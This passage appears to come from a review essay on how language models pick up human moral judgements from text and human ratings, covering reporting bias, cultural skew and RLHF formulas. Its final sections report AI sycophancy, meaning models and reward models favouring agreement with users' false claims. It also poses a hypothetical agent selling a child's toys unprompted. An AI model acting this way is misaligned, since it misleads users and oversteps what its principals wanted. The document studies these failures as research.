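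Later models don't always drift towards bad news. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, rephrase a text, continue it or take inspiration from it in chains of 50 steps. Rude and abusive language soon disappeared, and the two freer tasks produced more positive texts than rephrasing did. The researchers also tested the base versions of two of the models and found little difference in how toxic or positive the texts became. However, they measured tone, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted details, and a polite summary can still contain all the grim details of the original.

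### Moral labels without human labellers

Testing a base model directly would rule out the influence of ratings, but base models are bad at answering questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, addressed this problem with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. ICM labels a collection of claims (for example, that it's polite to quit a job with no notice) as true or false without using human labels.

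1. It gives a few of the claims random labels.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one it has already labelled, and uses the base model to propose a label.
3. It repairs contradictions, such as labels that make A better than B and B better than A.
4. It accepts the change if the labels as a whole now score higher. Occasionally it accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

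The score combines a penalty for contradictions with a measure of how well the labels predict one another:

Σ log P(label of claim *i* | claim *i*, all other claims and their labels)

P is the probability that the base model assigns. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four base models: two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They used human labels only to check the results. On 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. When the researchers asked the smaller Llama base model directly, it did barely better than chance.

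They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios, with 1,024 items for each of four approaches to morality. The results varied considerably.

| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Asked directly | With ICM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80% | 94% |
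| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

Training a model further on its own ICM labels worked about as well as training it on human labels. A reward model built from ICM labels was correct on 71% to 75% of new Norm Bank items, close to the accuracy of one built from human labels.

This is strong evidence for the weak version of the argument, since these base models had no post-training and ICM gave them no human verdicts to copy. It is less clear whether ICM finds moral knowledge or just a consistent pattern. Alizadeh and colleagues cite Farquhar and others, who argued that methods based on consistency alone often pick up irrelevant features. For example, labeling every claim by whether it sounds friendly would produce consistent labels. Requiring the labels to predict one another makes such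 mistakes less likely, but friendliness labels would also predict one another fairly well.

ICM's close agreement with human labels suggests that it found something near the idea the labellers had in mind. But the cases were easy. ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, and a few rules of thumb would settle many of the rest, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. Both collections had also been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training text.

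Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results for utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. Yet their sample item only requires comparing how pleasant two games of hide-and-seek were, one where a little brother giggled throughout and one that tired him out for his nap. People seldom write down verdicts on such comparisons, so a model that had mainly learned familiar verdicts would do poorly on them. A better test would use new cases in which friendliness and rightness diverge, such as a warm letter that tricks a pensioner out of her savings.

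Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for prejudice, using 8,094 statements that a certain group has a certain human right. The base models wrongly rejected 12% of them, their chatbot versions 10%, and ICM 4%. These rates may overstate the prejudice, because a model could be marked wrong for describing the world accurately. For example, the groups included people from North Korea, and the rights included leaving one's own country. All the models had lower error rates on statements that people *should* have the right.

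### Passing on a bias through descriptions

These studies all examined finished models, so they couldn't show which part of the training data caused a bias. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) controlled the training themselves in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They studied a bias about visual patterns, not morality, but their experiment is the cleanest test of whether language can pass a human bias to a machine.

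The researchers first needed patterns that people find natural. Each participant saw a grid of 16 red and white squares with one square covered, and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. Each completed grid then went to the next participant with a different square covered. As in iterated learning, the grids came to reflect the participants' shared expectations. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate the guesses and used it to produce new grids. These control grids had similar statistics to the human ones, but no person had shaped them directly.

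The next test was a game in which the player uncovers squares one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while hitting as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the control grids. An artificial agent trained only on human grids did better on the control grids, so training on the products of a human bias had not given it that bias.

The researchers then trained new agents that, while playing, also had to predict a numerical representation of a description of the grid. Some descriptions came from people, who used ideas such as a "U shape", while others were automatic lists of the row and column of every red square. Agents trained with the human descriptions did better on the human grids than on the control grids, as people do, and did worse on the control grids than the original agent. Agents trained with the automatic lists still did better on the control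 grids. The lists specified each grid completely, so the difference came from how people described the grids.

If morality works similarly, people's own accounts of what they did may convey more of their moral leanings than a record of their actions. A model might not learn what angered judges from thousands of sentences they imposed, but could learn it from their written opinions. However, a game with 16 squares is very different from ethics, so the result may not carry over.

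The researchers also had software write short programs to draw the grids. When the software could save useful pieces of program and reuse them, training with the programs made the agents more like people, just as human descriptions had. When it could use only basic commands, training with the programs had no reliable effect. So designers can pass on a bias without people's words if they can find another representation with the right concepts in it, though in this case the software still needed human grids to work from.

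### Whose judgements the models recover

The methods that recover a dislike of cruelty also recover many other human attitudes. ChatGPT's summaries preserved gender stereotypes as well as threats. ICM uses the same method to label claims about giving notice at work and claims about hurting people, though employment contracts are too recent for natural selection to have shaped feelings about them. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7 in BERT, which matched the average answer in Darmstadt, but the online workers were evenly divided. A human-like judgement in a model may therefore reflect an evolved prior, a prejudice or a local custom.

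Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of people in nations culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. They were more similar to those of people in richer countries and in countries where more people use the internet.

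Atari and colleagues think the likely cause is that people in Western, rich and highly educated societies wrote most of the training text, though they note that feedback from raters may contribute. Either way, much of what GPT learned was specific to certain societies. This doesn't rule out a universal moral core, because the survey covers religion, politics and family life, where nations differ widely. A dislike of unprovoked cruelty could be equally strong in every society, and in GPT, without affecting these results much.

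Some studies find that newer models make judgements that most people share. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) posed dilemmas about self-driving cars to 52 models. The larger models were fairly close to human preferences, such as saving people before animals and saving more lives rather than fewer, but updated versions were not reliably closer than earlier ones. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, to rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenes. The models ranked kinds of wrongdoing roughly as a national sample of Americans had, but they were more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience, and stricter about harm and unfairness.

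Kirgis compared language models with a sample of Americans, using a theory that divides morality into a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, which its proponents trace to evolution. The larger and more capable models from most developers were further from the American sample. One might expect the opposite if text conveyed the evolved balance between these concerns. However, Kirgis couldn't tell whether pretraining or post-training was responsible, and base models can differ in their values too.

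Small differences in such surveys mean little. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

### Biases that differ in strength from people's

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models had a stronger omission bias than people, which would be unexpected if models simply absorbed human biases from text. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting. In their first study, four models and 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set self-interest against helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required action. According to 404 Media's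 *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models also helped about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

The models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media reports that the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' by averages of 9.8 to 33.7. Both biases appeared again in dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues adapted from Reddit posts.

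To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version post-trained for chatbot use had both biases, while the base model had neither. Post-training was therefore the likely source, at least for Llama. It could also be the source of other human-like biases in chatbots, including those in ChatGPT's summaries, so nobody can confidently attribute these biases to human text without testing the base model.

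The result for the base model also fits poorly with step 3. Omission bias is common in people, so their writing ought to contain it, yet the model apparently didn't acquire it from training on that writing. Perhaps people show the bias when they face a choice but seldom express it in writing, or perhaps the base model answered too erratically for the bias to show.

Reluctance to harm someone with one's own hands, which some psychologists regard as an evolved response, also varies between models. In the trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People are much less willing to push the man than to pull the lever. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found a similar difference between hands-on and less direct harm in two versions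 of GPT-3.5.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) put each dilemma to two later OpenAI models 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, recommended pulling the lever in 99.2% of its answers and pushing the man in 40.1%. Both models recommended pulling more often than pushing, as people do, but the strength of this pattern depended heavily on the model.

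### How to tell evolved from cultural content

No examination of a single language model, however thorough, can reveal whether a judgement in it is evolved or cultural, because pretraining uses only text. If two worlds had exactly the same books, but children disliked cheats from birth in one and learned to dislike them from their parents in the other, pretraining on those books would produce the same model in both.

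Researchers might be able to distinguish evolved priors from customs by training separate models on writing from different languages or periods, matched for size and subject matter, and using a method such as ICM to look for the same judgements in each. The writers would come from different cultures but share much the same human nature, so an evolved prior should leave some trace in most of the models, while a custom such as giving notice at work should appear in only a few.

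Testing whether text in different languages carries the same biases would require a separate model trained on each language. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) compares biases in English, Hebrew and Russian, but a model trained on all three can apply in Hebrew what it learned from English. Atari and colleagues cite evidence that multilingual models reflect Western norms even when people write to them in other languages.

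The separate models could still agree because the societies that produced their training texts faced the same problems, rather than because people share the same biology. The most useful evidence would be leanings with no obvious practical purpose. Any society has reason to condemn theft, but it's harder to see why one would need stories about chin hairs turning into spiders. If models trained on unconnected literatures all favoured such details, an inborn quirk of human attention would be a better explanation than a shared problem. A moral equivalent would be harder to find. Condemning a man who kills by pushing someone more than a man who kills by pulling a lever might qualify, but a society could have good reasons to teach a special horror of hands-on killing.

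There are also practical difficulties. Religions and popular stories spread from one literature to another, and for most of history only a small minority could write. BERT developed its moral direction from only 3.3 billion words, which is small by current standards, but few older literatures come anywhere near that size.

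## What human writing leaves unsaid

Training on text can recover only what the text contains, and people leave out a great deal when they write, perhaps including the most basic things. For example, everyone knows that pain is bad, so people seldom have a reason to write it down. One objection to steps 2 and 3 of the argument is therefore that people state an evaluation less often the deeper and more widely shared it is, so a model trained on their writing may learn more about minor conventions, such as table manners, than about the foundations of morality.

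People's evaluations go unwritten for at least four reasons:

- People find some of them too obvious to state. Nobody writes that a babysitter should not sell the child's toys.
- People feel some of them in the body and struggle to put them into words. A nurse moving a patient with a broken hip can feel when to stop, but could hardly write instructions that would let someone else do it.
- People act on some that they would not admit to. A manager who prefers good-looking applicants writes that they were "a better fit".
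- Some people write little or nothing. Herders whose language has no newspapers may have strict rules about whom to feed in a drought, and toddlers care a great deal about being picked up.

### Reporting bias

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often something is true and how often people write that it is. Gordon and Van Durme named the problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They compared word counts from about a trillion words of web text with what everyone knows about the world. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "her eyes" were almost 400 times as common as those such as "her spleen", though nearly everybody has both.

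Where statistics on an event exist, researchers can measure the bias by comparing how often the event is mentioned with how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme did this for road and air accidents in the United States. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash, calculated from their figures. Because the web text also covers other years and countries, these ratios are useful mainly for comparing the rows with each other.

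| Type of crash | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Gordon and Van Durme offer two main explanations. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of quantity holds that speakers should be as informative as necessary but no more. People therefore skip what their readers already know. The other is that people write about what interests them. They mention things they value even when those things are unsurprising, so a report on a forest fire covers the people killed and the homes destroyed but seldom the chipmunks.

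This second tendency makes reporting bias less of a problem for learning values than for learning facts. The fire report is a poor record of which animals died, but it is good evidence that its readers care more about people than about chipmunks. A model that took word counts literally would badly misjudge how often people murder and breathe, but the same counts would help it learn that people find murder more alarming. The bias is more harmful when almost nobody breaks a norm, because there are few violations to write about.

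Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some basic knowledge never gets into text because it is innate or because children learn it before they can talk. Their examples include knowing that solid objects persist over time and that people act to get food and pleasure and to avoid suffering and loss. The second example comes close to describing evolved evaluative priors. If they are right, this is a problem for the strong version of the argument, because people have the least reason to write about the leanings that natural selection gave everyone.

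People may also not think of stating their assumptions about other people's minds, because these seem so trivial. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. An AI system needs some such assumptions to work out what people want, because it can't do so from their behaviour alone.

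Explicit priors have this difficulty too, because designers who list their assumptions about good and bad are also likely to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete handwritten list would be impossibly complex. They also point out that programmers may put such assumptions into a system without noticing, for instance by labelling training examples in ways that seem obvious but depend on a value judgement.

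### Whether larger models overcome the bias

A model could in principle work out what writers leave unsaid. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to estimate how often a person does various things in a lifetime, then compared these frequencies with word counts and with the models' scores. All three models were further from the estimated frequencies than the word counts were. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, where zero means identical, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77.

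All three models were further from reality than a simple word count. They did better than the count on some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated how often rare and dramatic ones happen. BERT's top completion for "The person is" was "killed". In one GPT-2 continuation of a story about a man turning on a tap, his blood sprayed everywhere.

These models are tiny by current standards, but making them larger may not be enough. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned images. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, described where things were in relation to one another. They then tested 32 versions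 of the OpenCLIP model, which differed in size and in how much of this data they had trained on. Larger models with more data were somewhat better at counting, but hardly any better at understanding "left of", "not" or "before". Adding captions translated from other languages made the results worse on three of the four skills, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

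People included the missing information much more often when asked for it. Annotators who followed the instructions from an older captioning project mentioned what was absent from the picture in 2% of their captions and referred to time in 2%. When Kamath and colleagues asked for these details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

Commercial models did far better than OpenCLIP. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, correctly answered 98% of the questions about position, 97% of those about before and after, and 65% of those about negation. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so the improvement could have come from scale or from data collected to fill the gaps in ordinary captions. Either way, the model learned most of what those captions leave out.

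### Pain, disgust and touch

Bodily feelings pose a different problem, because people may be unable to describe them even when asked. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,400 words. In one set of human ratings, 829 people had judged words on qualities such as valence (how good or bad the thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is). In another, 3,500 people had judged how strongly they experience each thing through each sense and by moving different parts of the body. The researchers gave almost the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

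For valence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. For arousal it was 0.64 for both, about the same as the agreement between two groups of people who had rated arousal separately (0.62).

The models did worse on bodily qualities than on others. For each model and quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no sign that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons for emotional and other non-bodily qualities. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

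Valence is the closest of these ratings to a judgement of good or bad, and a model with no senses learned it almost perfectly. Text therefore seems to convey that burns and vomit are bad, even if it conveys much less about what they are like. This gap is more likely to matter when a judgement depends on fine differences in sensation, such as whether a bandage that is too tight is worse than one that rubs. The study doesn't test this directly, since its ratings covered single words, not acts.

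GPT-4 came close to the human level for touch, taste and sensations inside the body, the senses most relevant to pain and disgust. It improved most over GPT-3.5 on qualities that people associate with sight, so learning from images probably helped. However, the two models differ in other ways, and the pattern was much weaker between PaLM and Gemini.

More recent models still differ from people in how they use this knowledge. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People doing this task often mention emotions and inner states. The models mentioned them much less and more often gave related words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each category came up for each noun. The best model's correlation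 with people was 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

When the researchers instead asked for ratings on 14 qualities, including emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human level of about 0.89. Larger models did better. So the models can report much of what people feel about these concepts, but only do so when asked. If the same is true of practical decisions, a model might describe a medical procedure as humiliating when asked, yet ignore this when planning a patient's day. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the gap to training on text prediction. Post-training may also contribute, because it trains chatbots to give tidy explanations.

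People's ratings can supply some of what their writing omits. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of how people experience 2,358 concepts through their senses and movements. They compared which concepts the model and people treated as similar, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. But training on the ratings in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's own ratings. A few thousand human judgements can therefore bring a model much closer to people, though perhaps only on tasks much like the one it was trained on.

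### What people hide and who is missing

People are reluctant to write about their own failings. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Other people often fill this gap. Few employees write that they took credit for a colleague's work, but plenty write that a colleague did this to them. Novels, court reports and anonymous forums also describe motives that people would not admit to under their own names. The hardest biases to recover are those that nobody notices, such as when a manager prefers good-looking applicants but sincerely believes they are a better fit.

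Chatbots may have learned more about selfishness than they show. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether three models could play people with antisocial and self-interested attitudes. None could do so fully, and a simulated population based on them would contain too few such people. The study attributes this to alignment training and describes it as an ability the models have lost, which suggests that they had learned it from human writing. An assistant that underestimates other people's selfishness will misjudge them, even if developers may be glad that the assistant itself isn't selfish.

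More data can help a model learn about people who write little, as long as they write something. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that a very large collection of images and text improved results more for languages with little data than for widely used ones. More data does not help with customs that nobody has recorded. Toddlers are an extreme case because adults write all the text about their interests. Parents write at length about what makes their children cry, so a model has plenty of evidence, but the interpretation is always the parents'.

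### How unstated norms show in text

The best reply to the objection is that people reveal norms without stating them. Gordon and Van Durme list several ways in which this happens with ordinary facts. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Moral writing works the same way:

- "She read his diary, but he forgave her" implies that reading someone's diary is wrong.
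- "He didn't even apologise" implies that he should have.
- "Sorry I'm late, the train broke down" implies that lateness needs an excuse, and that a broken-down train is a good one.

A model will better predict who apologises, who forgives and who is shocked if it has learned what counts as a wrong, even if no writer states the rule. Obvious rules can even be easier to learn this way, because the more widely people share a norm, the more uniformly they react when a character breaks it.

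An early attempt to use such clues failed. Shwartz and Choi had five models choose the more likely outcome of an event, then added sentences like "but it didn't break" to help them. Four of the five did worse, largely because they gave too little weight to the word "not". One model accepted as plausible that a cook ran out of onions but, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. Current models handle negation far better, so this is weak evidence against the reply today.

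Images, video and conversation supply some of what writing leaves out. A video of a playground shows a child's face when another child grabs her spade, whether or not anyone describes it. The study by Kamath and colleagues suggests a limit, since a model can learn to match pictures with captions without learning much of what the captions omit. Predicting the next moment of a video is more likely to require those details.

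Conversation is useful because people state the obvious to those who don't yet know it. Parents often tell toddlers to be gentle with the cat and to give things back to their owners. Grice's maxim predicts this, because these statements are informative to a two-year-old. Picture books and transcripts of family conversations contain many of the rules that adults never write for one another.

### Whether human values are mostly linguistic

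Some AI alignment researchers favour a more radical reply, that human writing leaves out less than the objection assumes because human values are themselves largely made of language. On this view, inborn rewards such as food and warmth guide people strongly when they are hungry or cold, but give them little guidance on how to live once those needs are met. People then rely on their idea of what they should do, which they learn from their culture, mostly through words.

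In the proposed mechanism, which resembles the training of a language model, the brain learns to predict what people say and so forms concepts such as fairness and loyalty. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to other ideas that people often mention with those concepts. Proponents think this explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate, and why a conversation or a book can change what a person values. If they are right, a language model learns from much the same material that people get their values from.

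Critics object that older bodily drives remain active even in people who are warm and well fed. The desire to impress one's friends, for example, may be as basic as hunger. They also suspect that the part of the mind that produces talk about values mainly handles social rules and justifies decisions made elsewhere in the mind. In that case, a model trained on such talk would learn which ideas are respectable or spread easily, and could miss much of what people want. Proponents reply that these drives work through language. Someone who craves admiration still has to learn what their community admires, which may be piety in one place and wealth in another.

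Both sides could be partly right if the drives supply the motivation and culture supplies most of the aims. The studies of word ratings are consistent with this. The models' near-perfect ratings of good and bad support the linguistic account, since GPT-3.5 learned without a body or images. But people tend to think of emotions and inner states when they hear an abstract word, which suggests that their concepts consist of more than links between words. The difference would matter most in situations nobody has described, where a person can consult their own feelings but a model has to extrapolate from other people's accounts.

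### The babysitter and the toys

Suppose a babysitter spends the evening selling a three-year-old's toys online and leaves the money on the kitchen table for the parents. Almost anyone would be appalled, but advice for babysitters doesn't mention it. It covers bedtimes, allergies and emergency numbers, because those are things a sensible babysitter might not know. A model could still learn the norm by combining things that people do write about:

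1. The toys belong to the child. Writers refer to "his train" and "her bear", and stories about small children are full of quarrels over whose toy it is.
2. People may sell only what is theirs or what the owner has asked them to sell. News reports and legal advice forums describe people who sold a flatmate's bicycle or a mother's ring, and how the owners reacted.
3. A babysitter is in charge for a few hours, for the family's benefit. Parents complain online about sitters who ate the birthday cake or borrowed the car, and selling the toys is plainly worse.
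4. Losing a favourite toy can devastate a small child. Parents write about driving for hours to fetch a forgotten rabbit.

Suppose the model has to continue a story in which two parents come home to find that the babysitter has sold their son's train set. Writers would nearly always make the parents furious, so a model that predicted gratitude would have a high loss. Training on many similar stories pushes the model to connect the four points, even if this story isn't in the training data.

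The model can learn the exceptions in the same way. If the parents had asked the babysitter to run their stall at a jumble sale, they would thank her for selling the train set. An explicit rule against selling toys would wrongly forbid that sale, and a designer probably wouldn't think to write such a rule anyway.

The story makes the task easier than real life, though, because it describes the sale and the model only has to react. An AI agent running a household would have to think of the norm unprompted. If the parents asked it to clear the playroom floor and save them some money this month, selling the toys would achieve both. The agent would have to realise that the parents would object, and the work of Chlapanis and colleagues suggests that a model may not use what it knows unless asked about it. A good test would therefore give agents many errands of this kind, never mention whose toys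 they are or whether anyone would miss them, and count how often the agents sell something without checking first.

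## What human ratings add and how they distort

Raters can judge an answer without identifying or stating the norm behind their judgment. For example, they can immediately reject a plan to clear the playroom by selling the toys. Ratings may therefore supply some of the evaluations that people leave out of their writing. What the model learns from ratings also depends on how developers turn people's choices into scores and on what the model had already learned from text.

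### From choices to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from text, changing its output from a word prediction to a single score. To fit the scores to the raters' choices, most use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

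Adding ten points to the score of every response to a request would not change the predictions of which one a rater will prefer, so a score shows how a response compares with the others, but not whether it is acceptable. If both responses in a pair are callous, the rater still has to pick one, and the less callous response gets the higher score.

The formula also treats all the raters as one person. Suppose 60% of raters think a man should lie to his dying mother about her lost savings, and the other 40% firmly disagree. The reward model will score the lie about 0.4 points above the truth, the same gap it would give if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the lie six times in ten.

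### How earlier training acts as a prior

When developers train the language model on these scores, they also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier predictions, partly because reward models sometimes give very high scores to poor text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the ideal result of this training:

P_tuned(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

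Here *y* is a response to a given request, and P_base(y) is its probability before training on the scores. By then the model has usually also learned from example answers. The number β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result.

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the base probability as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose someone asks what to do about a colleague who pads his expense claims. Before training on ratings, the model suggests a quiet word (A) nine times as often as it suggests reporting him (B). After training, the ratio of A to B is

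9 / e^(β × (r(B) − r(A)))

The two suggestions are equally common when β times B's reward advantage equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. B is more common above that value. If β is 1, raters would have to choose B, reporting the colleague, more than 90% of the time to make it the more common suggestion. If β is 5, a reward advantage of 0.44 is enough, which corresponds to raters choosing B 61% of the time. Whether the more common suggestion follows the text or the ratings therefore depends heavily on β, which developers choose.

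The threshold also depends on how much more often the model initially suggested A than B. If it suggested A a thousand times as often, the threshold would be 6.9 instead of 2.2. A response with zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it.

Strong training can also make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters favoured. If the model initially recommended the lie half the time in the dying mother case and β is 5, it will recommend it 88% of the time after training, although only 60% of raters favoured it. Pretraining has no such effect, because it rewards a model for matching how often people express each view.

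### What quick reactions can convey

A nurse who can't write down how to move a patient with a broken hip can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. In principle, ratings can capture judgements like hers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's judgement in creative and professional work is not captured by stated criteria. The researchers collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including decisions to accept academic papers, prizes for short stories and votes on jokes, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained one model on the texts and judgements, and gave another only the texts' scores on criteria that software had found and put into words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives.

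In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference. They captured the least in creative writing and peer review, and tended to capture less where more people took part in the judgement. When the researchers made a preference model rely more on stated criteria, it lost more of the unstated part of the preference.

None of the study's tasks involved moral questions, and most of the judgements came from the ordinary decisions of editors, voters and examiners rather than from paid raters. The study suggests that people's choices can teach a model things a list of rules would miss. But the choices also pass on whatever influenced them, whether or not anyone would defend it. A manager who unknowingly favours good-looking applicants would pass on that bias too.

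### How many ratings concern morality

Raters can react only to the cases they are shown, and most of these have little to do with right and wrong. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of about 170,000 comparisons. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items by the main human value involved. Practical information made up 37% of the items, general knowledge 31%, duty and accountability 10%, and justice and the rights of people and animals 3%. The remaining fifth concerned civility, empathy or well-being, and included a request for the fastest way to lose ten pounds.

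The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole collection. It assigned 1.76% of the items, about 3,000 comparisons, to justice and rights. Obi and colleagues doubt that so few can represent the full range of this category, which covers everything from slavery to hitting a dog. A model that has already learned from text that slavery is wrong may need only a few ratings before its answers reflect this. Three thousand comparisons are much less likely to teach it anything new about hard cases.

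The classifier found almost the same mix of values in the responses raters chose as in those they rejected, with 1.76% on justice and rights in both. The two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so the text it processed was often much the same for both. The similar results therefore don't show that the raters were morally indifferent, and the audit is better evidence of what the conversations were about than of what the raters approved of. The annotators did find some plainly bad replies among those chosen, including one that went along with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

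### Flattery

Raters also respond to how an answer makes them feel. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on ratings makes this worse. If a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability *p*, then light training changes that probability by approximately

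β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The change is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or disagree. If β is 0.2 and agreeing earns 1 more reward on average, a model that agrees half the time will agree about five percentage points more often, while one that agrees 2% of the time will hardly change.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that confirmed the user's mistake had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses produced more agreement on those questions as the number of responses grew, and less on the others.

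Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor responses that agree with the user. Agreement may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Using this penalty would mean overruling the raters, but only on agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the ratings directly, using a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In checks, the model's judgments matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the alternative did, and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference between those two figures, in percentage points, for moral claims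 that the model judged invalid.

| Collection | Who rated | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
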